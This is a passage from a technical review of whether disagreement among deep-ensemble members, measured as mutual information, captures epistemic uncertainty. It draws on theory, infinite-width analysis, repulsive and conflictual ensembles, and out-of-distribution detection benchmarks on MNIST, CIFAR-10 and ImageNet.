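The theorem also assumes that one parameter setting fits each weighted dataset best and that training finds it. All the variation would then come from resampling and none from the seed. In the experiments, most of it came from the seed, so the networks did not meet the theorem's assumptions, and we have no proof that the bootstrap estimate was close to the Bayesian mutual information for them. The experiments do show that the ensemble score resembles the larger part of a plausible estimator.

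All four tasks used the test sets that come with the data, so every input belonged to a class the networks had trained on. The ensemble score might fall short of the bootstrap estimate by a larger or smaller amount on otters than on cats, and either difference would change how well the score separates the two.

It's also unclear whether training randomness is epistemic uncertainty, if epistemic means that more data would reduce it. Jain and Bates advise practitioners that a bigger ensemble may reduce this part of the uncertainty more than extra data would. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats whole ensembles as the members of a larger ensemble. As each of these ensembles grows, their averaged predictions converge and the disagreement between them goes to zero. The same set of networks can therefore get a high score when each network counts as a member, but a score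 near zero when they are averaged in large groups first.

### Errors that all the members share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, agree that ensembles capture training randomness, but they draw a less favourable conclusion. They distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- the model may be unable to represent the truth;
- the training method may lead to systematic errors;
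- a different training set might have given a different result;
- so might a different seed;
- the test inputs may come from another distribution.

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seed. Jain and Bates regard this as good enough because the seed accounts for most of the variation they measured. But they compared the seed's effect only with that of the training set, and their theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth.

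Jiménez and colleagues base their case on the bias–variance decomposition. The expected loss of a prediction is the sum of the noise in the labels, the bias (how far the average trained model is from the truth) and the variance (how far individual models are from that average). Disagreement between ensemble members can measure only the variance.

They illustrate this with a one-dimensional regression problem. On the left, the true function oscillates rapidly and there is almost no noise, while on the right it is smooth and the noise is large. We want high epistemic uncertainty on the left, where the function is hard to learn. But regularisation, which keeps networks from fitting the data too closely, prevented the ensemble from following the oscillations. Its members made much the same error, so its epistemic uncertainty there was low. The error instead raised the aleatoric estimate far above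 the true noise.

If five classifiers all call an otter a cat, their shared error is no reason to prefer the posterior to the ensemble. Jiménez and colleagues point out that no distribution over predictions shows which prediction is correct, so exact Bayesian inference with the same model can be just as wrong without any sign of disagreement.

### Infinitely wide networks

For infinitely wide networks, we can write down the distribution of trained members exactly. Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that such a network, trained with squared loss and small steps, ends up computing

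$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big)$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and their labels, and $f_0$ is the function the network computed before training. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for another. In this limit it is the same for every random start and stays fixed during training.

On the training inputs, the formula gives $f(X)=y$ for every member. Elsewhere, each member's prediction still depends partly on its initial function. If $\Theta(x,X)$ is close to zero, training barely changes the prediction at $x$ from its value at random initialisation. The members disagree at $x$ because they started from different random functions, and training removes those differences only where the kernel connects $x$ to the training data. In this limit, the formula gives the same function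 for every member only if their initial functions are the same, for instance all zero. Kirsch's claim that all members converge to the same function therefore needs that assumption.

For infinitely wide networks, the variance of an ensemble's predictions can be calculated exactly, but it generally differs from the posterior variance. At initialisation, such a network is a draw from a Gaussian process with some covariance $K$. Training changes its predictions according to the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$, which generally differs from $K$. For example, if there is one training input $x_1$ with target $y$ and one test input $x$, $K$ is 1 at each input and 0.3 between them, and $\Theta$ is 2 at each and 1 between them, then a trained member predicts $f_0(x)+0.5\,(y-f_0(x_1))$, where $f_0$ is the network at initialisation. The variance of this prediction over random initialisations is $1+0.25-0.3=0.95$,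 whereas the posterior variance is $1-0.3^2=0.91$ if the prior has covariance $K$ and $2-1^2/2=1.5$ if it has covariance $\Theta$.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh proposed a correction in 2020, which D'Angelo and Fortuin list among several attempts to make ensembles Bayesian by adding random functions. Each member's network is added to its own random function with covariance $\Theta-K$, which stays fixed while the network is trained so that their sum fits the data. The sum starts with covariance $\Theta$, the same kernel that governs how training changes it, so the trained members are exact posterior draws for a prior with covariance $\Theta$. If the labels are noisy, one also has to add fresh noise to each member's labels and penalise how far its parameters move from their starting values.

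In the noise-free case, the members of an ordinary ensemble of infinitely wide networks never disagree more than those of the corrected ensemble, at any input. This is because the formula is linear in the initial function and the extra function is independent of it, so the extra function can only add to the variance. In the example, the uncorrected variance is 0.95, but it should be 1.5. This result applies to squared loss, and networks in this limit don't learn new features, unlike practical classifiers. A correct posterior also doesn't solve the problem that D'Angelo and Henning found with the priors of common architectures.

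Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied a simpler model in which the hidden features are random and fixed and only the last layer is trained. When there are more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many such models is identical to one infinitely wide model. They conclude that an ensemble has little accuracy advantage over a single larger model. The result also implies that each member's distance from the average is the error it makes by having too few features. Making the members wider would reduce their disagreement without any new data, so high disagreement need not mean that the data are lacking.

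### Repulsive and corrected ensembles

For networks of ordinary width, an older remedy is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of the right size to every training step. The noise keeps the members from settling, and in the long run they visit each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. Wild and colleagues compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles that use this noise, and with a version that also makes the members repel each other. No method was consistently best across eight regression datasets.

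They attribute this to the small number of members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, each member settled into a nearby minimum and stayed there, so the three methods ended up in the same places. The noise would even out the proportions only if members could cross between minima, which can take far longer than training lasts in practice. Even 20 exact posterior draws would represent 2,000 minima poorly.

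D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsive ensembles work without the noise. They train all the members together, and at each step the parameters $w_i$ of member $i$ move in the direction

$$\nabla_{w_i}\ln p(w_i \mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}$$

where $k$ is a kernel such as the RBF, which is large when two members are close. The left-hand term pulls the member towards higher posterior probability, and the other term pushes it away from its neighbours. The fraction is an estimate of the gradient of the log density of the members themselves. If the members are already distributed like the posterior, the two terms cancel and the distribution stops changing. The match with the posterior is exact only for infinitely many members.

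Pushing parameters apart does not always make ensemble members disagree, because very different parameters can give the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried a version in which members repel each other when their outputs on a batch of training inputs are similar. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists other versions that apply the repulsion to hidden features or to the gradients of the output with respect to the input.

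In a one-dimensional regression problem with two clusters of training points, HMC gave high uncertainty in the gap between them. Ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between parameters did not, but ensembles with repulsion between outputs closely matched HMC. An ordinary ensemble would therefore give a low novelty score to an unseen class that fell in such a gap, even though the posterior is uncertain there.

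The gains were smaller with images. D'Angelo and Fortuin trained on photographs of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, using a measure of disagreement between the members to detect the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 97.5% for an ordinary ensemble and at most 98.0% with repulsion between outputs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar, repulsion raised it from 73.6% to at most 75.8%. When they instead used the ensemble's total entropy to detect the house numbers, the AUROC was 84.3% for the ordinary ensemble and at most 79.5% with repulsion between outputs. Making the members more diverse improved detection by disagreement, as the theory would lead us to expect, but the total entropy of an ordinary ensemble detected the house numbers better.

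## Experiments that vary network size and training data

Few people have the computing power to compare an ensemble with a carefully sampled posterior. A less computationally demanding test is to change the amount of training data or the size of the networks and check whether the score rises or falls as expected. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) state in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training data grow, and should rise as the network becomes more expressive, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

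### What exact mutual information does

Exact mutual information meets the expectation about data on average. Let $Y$ be the label of a test input and $Y'$ the label of one additional training input, and take the existing training data and both inputs as given. The expected fall in mutual information from learning $Y'$ is

$$I(Y;\theta)-I(Y;\theta\mid Y')=\big(H(Y)-H(Y\mid\theta)\big)-\big(H(Y\mid Y')-H(Y\mid\theta,Y')\big)$$

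Regrouping the four entropies turns the right-hand side into

$$I(Y;Y')-I(Y;Y'\mid\theta)$$

Once we know the parameters, one label provides no information about another, so the second term is zero. The first term is a mutual information, so it can't be negative. The expected fall therefore equals the information that the new label provides about the test label.

More training data may carry no information about the labels of inputs unlike those in the training set. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a problem in which every training label is a coin flip, while a hidden bit determines the labels of a second kind of input that never appears in training. Mutual information for the second kind stays at 0.693 nats however many training examples one collects, but a single labelled example of that kind reduces it to zero.

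In another of Young's examples, which uses a Gaussian process, more data raised the mutual information from 0.0115 nats with two training points to 0.0145 with 32. This doesn't contradict the proof, because Young measures information about only one hidden variable. The labels remain correlated even when that variable is known, so the second term is no longer zero.

The proof also averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. Suppose 99% of a model's posterior weight is on parameter settings that give probability 1 to an image showing a cat, and 1% is on settings that give probability 1 to a dog. The mutual information is 0.056 nats. If the next few training labels favour the dog settings until the weights are equal, the mutual information rises to 0.693 nats. Such labels have low probability under the model, so they contribute little to the average, but they may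 occur in the actual training data if the model's prior is badly wrong.

The expectation about network size has less support. For Bayesian linear regression with $k$ uncorrelated features, $n$ training examples, prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Fellaji and colleagues give the epistemic part of the variance as

$$\frac{k}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

so doubling the number of features doubles it. For networks they have only a weaker result. A large model's mutual information is at least the average over the smaller models obtained by freezing some of its parameters, but a particular smaller model can exceed that average. Common initialisation schemes also give smaller weights to wider layers, so a wide network doesn't strictly contain the narrow one with the same prior.

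### What ordinary ensembles did

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ten ResNet-18s, a common type of image classifier, on subsets of CIFAR-10. The average score on test images rose with more data up to about 1,000 images, then fell. Images the ensemble misclassified had clearly higher scores than those it classified correctly when the subsets were large, but about the same scores when the subsets were small.

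The experiments on network size used ensembles of ten multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. On MNIST, the score fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew, when it was expected to rise. On CIFAR-10, the score was low for large networks trained on little data, where uncertainty was expected to be highest. This region is the "hole" in the paper's title. The larger networks were somewhat more accurate than the smaller ones, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

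The number of training steps may explain part of the hole. Fellaji and Pennerath trained the CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the training set, regardless of its size. Unless they also changed the batch size, a network with 1% of the images took about 1% as many steps as a network with all of them. A barely trained network usually spreads its probability over all the classes. The average member entropy is then high, so its bound on the score is low.

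The hole affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. When CIFAR-10 ensembles were tested with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, AUROC fell below 50% for large networks trained on little data, meaning the house numbers tended to score lower than the familiar photographs. AUROC also fell below 50% for small networks trained on a lot of data, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

Fellaji and colleagues then counted how often the score moved in the expected direction, down with more training data and up with a larger network. They trained ensembles of ten MLPs on between 0.5% and 100% of the available data, and each larger training set contained the smaller ones. Each MLP had two hidden layers, ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. For ordinary ensembles on CIFAR-10, the score fell in only 42% of the steps to a larger training set and rose in only 15% of the steps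 to a larger network.

They conclude that the posterior approximation must be at fault, since exact mutual information would fall with more data. This is plausible but too strong, because they use a test-set average to estimate the expected value in the proof, which is taken over possible training labels, not test images. Even with an exact posterior, mutual information could also fail to fall if the model is misspecified.

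### The conflictual loss

Fellaji and colleagues attribute the hole to the lack of anything that makes the networks disagree when data are scarce. Label smoothing, a common technique that trains networks towards less confident predictions, pushes them all towards the same uniform prediction. With MC-dropout on CIFAR-10, it cut the share of data steps in which the score fell from 77% to 38%. The conflictual loss does the opposite and pushes each network towards a different class:

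1. Assign a favoured class to each network, so that ten classes require ten networks (or a multiple of ten).
2. For every training image, add to the usual loss a small penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to its favoured class.
3. Train each network separately with its own loss, and compute the score as usual.

The loss for a network that favours class $c$ is

$$L_c(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\big(\ln p(y\mid x,\theta)+\lambda\ln p(c\mid x,\theta)\big)$$

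The experiments use $\lambda = 0.05$, which has the same effect as adding one fake example labelled $c$ for every 20 real ones. The table compares the resulting ensembles with ordinary ones. Its last two columns are averages over all network sizes and amounts of data. The OOD inputs are images of clothing for MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs for the house numbers, and house numbers for CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Ensemble | Score fell with more data | Score rose with network size | Average score | OOD AUROC |
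|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0.014 | 88.3% |
| MNIST | Conflictual | 100% | 96% | 0.245 | 86.2% |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 88% | 17% | 0.079 | 77.2% |
| House numbers | Conflictual | 97% | 98% | 0.427 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 42% | 15% | 0.102 | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Conflictual | 98% | 100% | 0.507 | 74.2% |

The conflictual loss was designed to fix only the trend with training data, but it also restored the trend with network size, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. The effect on the size trend surprised Fellaji and colleagues, who suggested that larger networks amplify the conflict between the favoured classes.

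Restoring the trends improved detection much less. AUROC rose by 5.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 on house numbers, but fell by 2.1 on MNIST. The ensembles also became worse at identifying their own mistakes on house numbers, where their score fell from 82.6% to 78.2%.

The added disagreement also doesn't measure a lack of data. Even if the networks have learned perfectly that an image shows a cat, minimising the conflictual loss requires each of the nine networks that favour another class to give its favoured class a probability of $0.05/1.05$, or 4.8%. The score is then 0.099 nats, and more data would not lower it, because the penalty grows in proportion to the training set. A conflictual ensemble can therefore follow both trends without being close to the Bayesian posterior.

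### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch offers an explanation for why larger networks disagree less, based on his result that large ensembles hardly disagree with each other. To see why they don't, divide many separately trained networks into groups and average the predictions within each group. By the chain rule of mutual information, the score of the whole collection splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;\text{network})=I(Y;\text{group})+I(Y;\text{network}\mid\text{group})$$

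The score of the whole collection is the disagreement between the groups' averages plus the disagreement within groups. As the groups grow, the score within each group and the score of the whole collection both approach the value for infinitely many networks, so their difference, the disagreement between groups, must go to zero.

Suppose two of four networks classify an otter as a cat with probability 1, and the other two classify it as a dog with probability 1, so the score is 0.693 nats. If the networks are split into two groups with one of each kind, both groups predict 50–50 and the disagreement between them is zero. If the two cat networks are grouped together instead, all 0.693 nats lie between the groups. Such lopsided groups are rare when the groups are large and chosen at random.

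The speed of the collapse follows from the earlier result on small ensembles. With many groups of $M$ networks, the expected disagreement between groups equals the amount by which the score of an $M$-member ensemble falls short of the mutual information. When disagreement is small, this shortfall is about $1/M$ of the mutual information, or about an eighth for groups of eight. In Kirsch's toy regression, with four training points from a noisy sine curve and ten groups of up to 64 networks, the disagreement between groups fell as the groups grew. Random forests, which average decision trees, behaved the same way, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

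For a more realistic test, Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. (The networks are Wide-ResNet-28-1s according to the text and appendix, but are labelled ResNet-50s in a figure caption.) He divided the same networks into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of 12. As group size increased, scores on the house numbers moved towards zero and AUROC slowly declined.

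Kirsch attributes the decline in AUROC directly to the collapse, but the number of groups also fell from 24 to two. When disagreement is small, averaging within groups divides every image's expected score by about the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But a score from two groups is much noisier than one from 24, and noise disturbs the ranking. Making the groups larger while keeping their number fixed would separate the two effects.

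### Wide networks as implicit ensembles

The collapse between groups has been proved, but the explanation for wide networks is a conjecture. Kirsch conjectures that each wide network acts as an "implicit ensemble", averaging over many internal parts much as a group averages over its members. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its score would shrink for the same reason.

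To test this, he trained ensembles of ten MLPs on MNIST. The narrowest had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many in each. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Width | Average score, digits | Average score, clothing | Ratio | AUROC, score | AUROC, ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
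| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| ×64 | 0.010 | 0.114 | 11.0 | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

The score fell on both kinds of image as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed between 98% and 99%. The conjecture fits this result, but other explanations do too. Dern and colleagues' models with random features, for example, also disagree less as they get wider.

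Kirsch also appeals to the infinite-width limit, where he expects disagreement to vanish, though he calls the connection speculative. But disagreement away from the training inputs persists in that limit, and *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives a formula for it. Kirsch's results look more like convergence to a positive value than to zero, since the score for clothing barely changed between 32 and 128 times the original width. This is only suggestive, because the theory assumes squared loss and Kirsch trained with the usual classification loss.

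### Extracting smaller networks from a large one

If a wide network is an implicit ensemble, one might be able to recover its members. Kirsch took a single MNIST network 64 times as wide as the original and looked for ten smaller networks inside it, without retraining its weights. For each one, he trained masks that select some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The training rewarded masks that differed from each other and gave a low loss on the digits.

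The ten extracted networks had nearly the same distribution of scores as an ensemble of ten separately trained full-width networks. Their AUROC with the score approached that of an ensemble of narrower networks. But when Kirsch used entropy instead, the extracted ensemble was worse at detecting clothing than the single wide network it came from.

This is weak evidence for implicit ensembling. The training explicitly rewarded different masks, and a network with so many spare units may contain ten different digit classifiers even if its own prediction isn't an average of them. Kirsch acknowledges that successful extraction doesn't prove implicit ensembling.

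The averaging is easier to see in large image classifiers, many of which compute features for each part of an image and average them before the final layer. Kirsch removed the averaging step so that the network gave a separate prediction for each tile of the image, and treated these tiles as ensemble members. He then measured how strongly accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on ImageNet-v2, a harder test set for ImageNet classifiers, using a covariance for which higher is better. For ResNet-152, replacing the original network's entropy with the score from a 7 × 7 grid of tiles raised the covariance from 0.046 to 0.054. The tile score lowered it from 0.046 to 0.043 for ResNeXt-101 and, with a 16 × 16 grid, from 0.043 to 0.037 for MaxViT, a transformer.

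Kirsch calls these results mixed but promising. All the test images belong to known classes, so the results show how well the score identifies mistakes, not new classes. Predictions from different tiles may also differ because one tile contains, for example, a dog's head and another a sofa, even if the model has learned to recognize both.

### A smaller score can still rank inputs well

In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, the scores fell as the networks got wider, but AUROC rose slightly, from 82.4% to 84.8%. AUROC can improve while every score falls because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. The average score fell by a factor of about four on digits but only about two on clothing. The difference between the two averages shrank from 0.188 to 0.100, while the ratio of the clothing average to the digit average rose from 5.7 to 11.5.

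This doesn't always happen, as the AUROCs below 50% on CIFAR-10 show. Even when the score ranks clothing above digits more reliably, it may not be specific to new classes. Kirsch also computed it on Dirty-MNIST, a noisier set of digits, where it averaged 0.183 for the narrowest networks and 0.081 for the widest, or about 80% and 73% of the average for clothing. An ensemble that separates clothing from clean digits may therefore still give many false alarms on noisy ones.

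A threshold is much more sensitive to network width than a ranking is. A threshold of 0.15 falls between the narrowest networks' averages for digits and clothing, but the widest networks' average for clothing is only 0.110, so with them the average piece of clothing would be classified as familiar. A threshold of 0.035 is well above the widest networks' average for digits but below the narrowest networks' average, so with the narrowest networks it would flag many ordinary digits as novel.

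Training settings can shift the score in the same way. Young analyses linear models with more parameters than training examples, which fit the data exactly. In these models, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the random initial parameters, so doubling this scale quadruples the variance even with the same data. With 60 parameters and 20 examples, simulated ensembles matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%.

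Longer training can also remove disagreement that should remain. Young trained eight small networks on simulated problems in which a hidden bit sets the probability of a label to either 10% or 90%. The examples provide no information about the bit, so the best single prediction is 50%, and every network learned to make it. The score fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true mutual information stayed at 0.368. Networks trained on many such problems differ from an ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset, but the example shows that successful training can make the score uninformative.

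Anyone who changes the architecture or the training procedure has to reset the detection threshold. One way is to set it at a fixed percentile of the new ensemble's scores on familiar images held out from training. This fixes the share of familiar images the detector flags, but the share of new classes it catches can still vary.

### Shared pretraining and mixed architectures

Most of the experiments so far used networks trained from scratch, but many practitioners now start from a network pretrained on a large dataset. The ensemble members then share a starting point, which removes most of the random variation in their initial parameters. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) cites earlier work reporting that networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to end up near the same minimum of the loss and lack diversity.

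Direct measurements of how much this lowers the score are hard to find. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compares several kinds of ensemble on randomly initialised and pretrained networks. It reports their performance on CIFAR-100 but not how much their members disagree.

The evidence is clearer for ensembles that share weights throughout training. In BatchEnsemble, the members share most of their weights and each adds only a small adjustment. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that four such members trained on MNIST hardly ever disagreed, whether the test images were familiar, altered or OOD, while separately trained networks disagreed substantially. Fine-tuning lets every weight change, so it may reduce disagreement less.

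Fellaji and colleagues' experiments on house numbers and CIFAR-10 involved another form of sharing, since all their MLPs took as input features from the same pretrained ResNet-34 instead of the images. If such a network produces the same features for an otter as for a cat, each MLP makes the same prediction for both, so the otter and the cat get the same score however many MLPs there are.

*EMoE* (2025), which estimates uncertainty in image generators, reports informative disagreement even among four publicly available versions from one model family. Developers had presumably trained these versions further for different purposes, which creates more variation than changing the random seed. The result may not apply to classifiers.

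Architecture affects how much ensemble members disagree, even when each starts from its own random parameters. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five graph neural networks on data such as molecules and road networks. A graph neural network repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. Separately trained members converged to very similar predictions, and ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results. On classification tasks, an ensemble gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% in well-known experiments on images. Vieira and colleagues link the similarity to the smoothing caused by combining neighbours' features, and derive a bound on the members' disagreement that depends on this smoothing.

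Combining different architectures should make members less likely to rely on the same features, but there also seem to be no measurements of its effect on the score. It could distort the score, because architectures can differ in how confident they typically are. Suppose one network gives "cat" 99% and another gives it 60%, with the rest on "dog". They agree on the most probable class, but the score is 0.143 nats. If the second network is less confident about all images, part of every score reflects this difference between the architectures rather than the image.

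## Benchmark tests on inputs from unseen classes

Most of the experiments so far used small images and few classes. Larger benchmarks test the score on hundreds of familiar classes and several kinds of unfamiliar images. The score did badly in a well-known 2022 test and better in some later ones, though much of the difference comes from which measures researchers compared it with.

### A poor result on ImageNet

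Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes, changing only the random seed. They then tried to detect images from other classes, using nine test sets. One set, Near-ImageNet-200, contains ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes. The others are Caltech-45 and Openimage-O (photographs from two other collections), iNaturalist (photographs of species), Textures, two sets of medical images, random noise, and ImageNet-O (images that a trained network had classified with high confidence).

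The table gives AUROC and FPR@95, in that order, for two of these sets and averaged over all nine. Its last two rows use energy, another detection measure, which the next subsection explains.

| Measure | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network's entropy | 78.2% / 82.3% | 89.6% / 59.2% | 86.0% / 62.1% |
| Ensemble entropy | 79.7% / 80.9% | 91.1% / 57.2% | 88.2% / 58.0% |
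| Average member entropy | 79.8% / 80.4% | 91.7% / 52.3% | 88.1% / 57.5% |
| The score | 77.9% / 84.2% | 82.0% / 90.1% | 83.5% / 78.8% |
| One network's energy | 76.0% / 82.6% | 90.8% / 46.2% | 88.6% / 47.7% |
| Average energy | 77.6% / 80.5% | 92.4% / 40.1% | 90.2% / 43.4% |

Ensemble mutual information had the worst average of the six measures. On iNaturalist, the threshold that identified 95% of one group of images correctly got 90% of the other group wrong. The entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth of the computation, got only 59% wrong. On Near-ImageNet-200, mutual information did about as well as a single network's entropy, but no measure did well there. Xia and Bouganis note that Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales had already reported poor results for mutual information on ImageNet in 2021.

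The cause was the tension described earlier between high average member entropy and a high score. The unfamiliar images made every network unsure, so they got low scores. Average member entropy worked well for the same reason that the score worked badly. (Xia and Bouganis write at one point that average member entropy is much *lower* on OOD data. This must be a slip, because their AUROCs for it are far above 50%, so it was usually higher.)

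The score could still have been a useful supplement if unfamiliar images caused more disagreement than familiar ones at the same level of average member entropy. Xia and Bouganis checked this on three of the sets. On Textures, the score was slightly higher for unfamiliar images, and ensemble entropy, which is the sum of the two quantities, did better than average member entropy alone. On the other two sets, the score had nearly the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar images, and including it made detection slightly worse. The score also varied much less than average member entropy, so ensemble entropy and average member entropy gave similar results.

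### Why ensembles help without the score

Averaging the entropies of five networks still improved on a single network, lowering FPR@95 from 62.1% to 57.5%. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as a separate novelty detector. One network may have high entropy on an otter but low entropy on a badger, and another may do the reverse. Averaging their entropies lets each compensate for the other's mistakes, just as averaging their predictions improves accuracy on familiar classes.

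They make the argument precise by rescaling each network's entropy into a probability $q_m$ that the input is OOD. For an input that really is OOD, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M q_m\right)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(-\ln q_m)$$

and the same holds for familiar inputs with $1-q_m$ in place of $q_m$. If three networks give an otter probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being OOD, their average is 0.6, with a log loss of 0.51. The average of their separate losses is 0.61. The inequality compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best member might still beat it, and it applies to log loss, not to AUROC. But it does explain how an ensemble can help even if disagreement is no higher on new classes than on familiar ones.

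The argument applies to any detection measure, so Xia and Bouganis also averaged one that works better than entropy. The energy of an input is

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_{k=1}^K e^{v_k}$$

where $v_k$ is the network's logit for class $k$, and higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Energy uses information that the softmax function discards. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse give the same probabilities as logits of 1, −2 and −3, so every measure based on entropy treats the two cases alike. Their energies are −4.07 and −1.07. If familiar animals usually produce large logits, the second case is more suspicious, even though the network is equally confident that the animal is a cat.

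Average energy had the best overall results in the test, with an FPR@95 of 43.4% across the nine sets. Its advantage came from images that looked less like the training classes. On images from similar classes, its AUROC was 77.6%, no better than that of ensemble mutual information.

### Confident mistakes

ImageNet-O was the exception, and there the score performed best. Its images come from new classes, but a trained ResNet had given confident predictions for them. Xia and Bouganis suspect that such images make each ensemble member more confident, which allows the members to disagree strongly. If one network labels an otter a cat with high confidence and another labels it a dog with high confidence, both have low entropy. Average member entropy therefore fails to flag the otter, but the score detects it because the networks disagree.

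ImageNet-O also puts entropy at a disadvantage because it consists of images on which a network had been confident. A single network's entropy had an AUROC of only 76.5% there, compared with 86.0% on average, so mutual information's lead is partly due to entropy's poor performance on this dataset. Schweighofer and colleagues, who prefer pairwise divergence to mutual information, also compared uncertainty measures on ImageNet-O. Their comparison may therefore favour measures of disagreement more than a comparison on a random sample of new classes would.

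Confident mistakes also occur in machine translation. Xia and Bouganis cite a 2021 study by Malinin and Gales in which translation models sometimes copied an unfamiliar input with high confidence instead of translating it. Measures of disagreement detected this behaviour. Low entropy is misleading here because copying word by word leaves little doubt about the next word.

### Newer comparisons

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *probly*, which presents a software package for estimating uncertainty and a benchmark of its methods. They used the score to detect OOD inputs with deep ensembles of ten members. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned ResNet-50s on all 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images from similar classes came from SSB-hard, which contains the ImageNet-21K classes most easily confused with the familiar ones, and from NINCO, whose creators checked every image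 to confirm it shows no familiar class. Textures and iNaturalist provided more distant images. For CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18s from scratch and used CIFAR-100 as the similar dataset and four other datasets as distant ones.

| AUROC | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, distant | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| One network, temperature scaling | 78.8% | 80.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
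| Deep ensemble, the score | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 68.1% | 79.8% | 89.9% | 93.5% |
| Rank of the score | 7th of 24 | 6th of 24 | 4th of 27 | 5th of 27 |

The ranks count the single network as one of the methods. The score beat it in all four columns. The apparent contradiction with the 2022 result comes from a weaker single network rather than an improvement in the score as a detector. On iNaturalist, the score's AUROC was 81.5%, almost the same as Xia and Bouganis's 82.0%. The single network's entropy reached 89.6% on iNaturalist in the older test, while a single network averaged only 77.9% on iNaturalist and Textures in the newer one. The tests differ in the number of classes and the training procedure, so we can't tell which of these made the newer baseline weaker.

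The score's advantage depends on the baseline. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant, which changes the network's confidence but never its most probable class. Applied to one network, it beat the ten-member score on similar ImageNet classes, though not on the other three tests. Hofman and colleagues also do not compare the score with ensemble entropy or average member entropy from the same networks, the comparison in which it did worse in 2022. Their benchmark is therefore stronger evidence for using deep ensembles in OOD detection than for using disagreement between their members.

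The division into similar and distant classes is also rough. SSB-hard and NINCO both count as similar, but the score had an AUROC of 71.7% on SSB-hard and 84.9% on NINCO. It did better on NINCO than on Textures (82.5%) and iNaturalist, which count as distant. People's judgement of how closely two classes are related is evidently an imperfect guide to how easily a network can separate them.

### Does another measure of disagreement work better?

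The credal wrapper outperformed mutual information in every column, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. It trains ten networks in the same way as a deep ensemble, so most of the difference probably comes from how it measures uncertainty. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. Its measure of epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among all predictions within these ranges.

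Suppose an ensemble has two members, and one gives two classes 90% and 10% while the other gives each 50%. The score is 0.102 nats and the credal gap is 0.368. If the second member instead gives 10% and 90%, the score rises to 0.368 but the credal gap stays the same. The credal measure responds as strongly when one member is confident and the other is unsure as when the two contradict each other. This could be useful if an otter makes only some networks unsure, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

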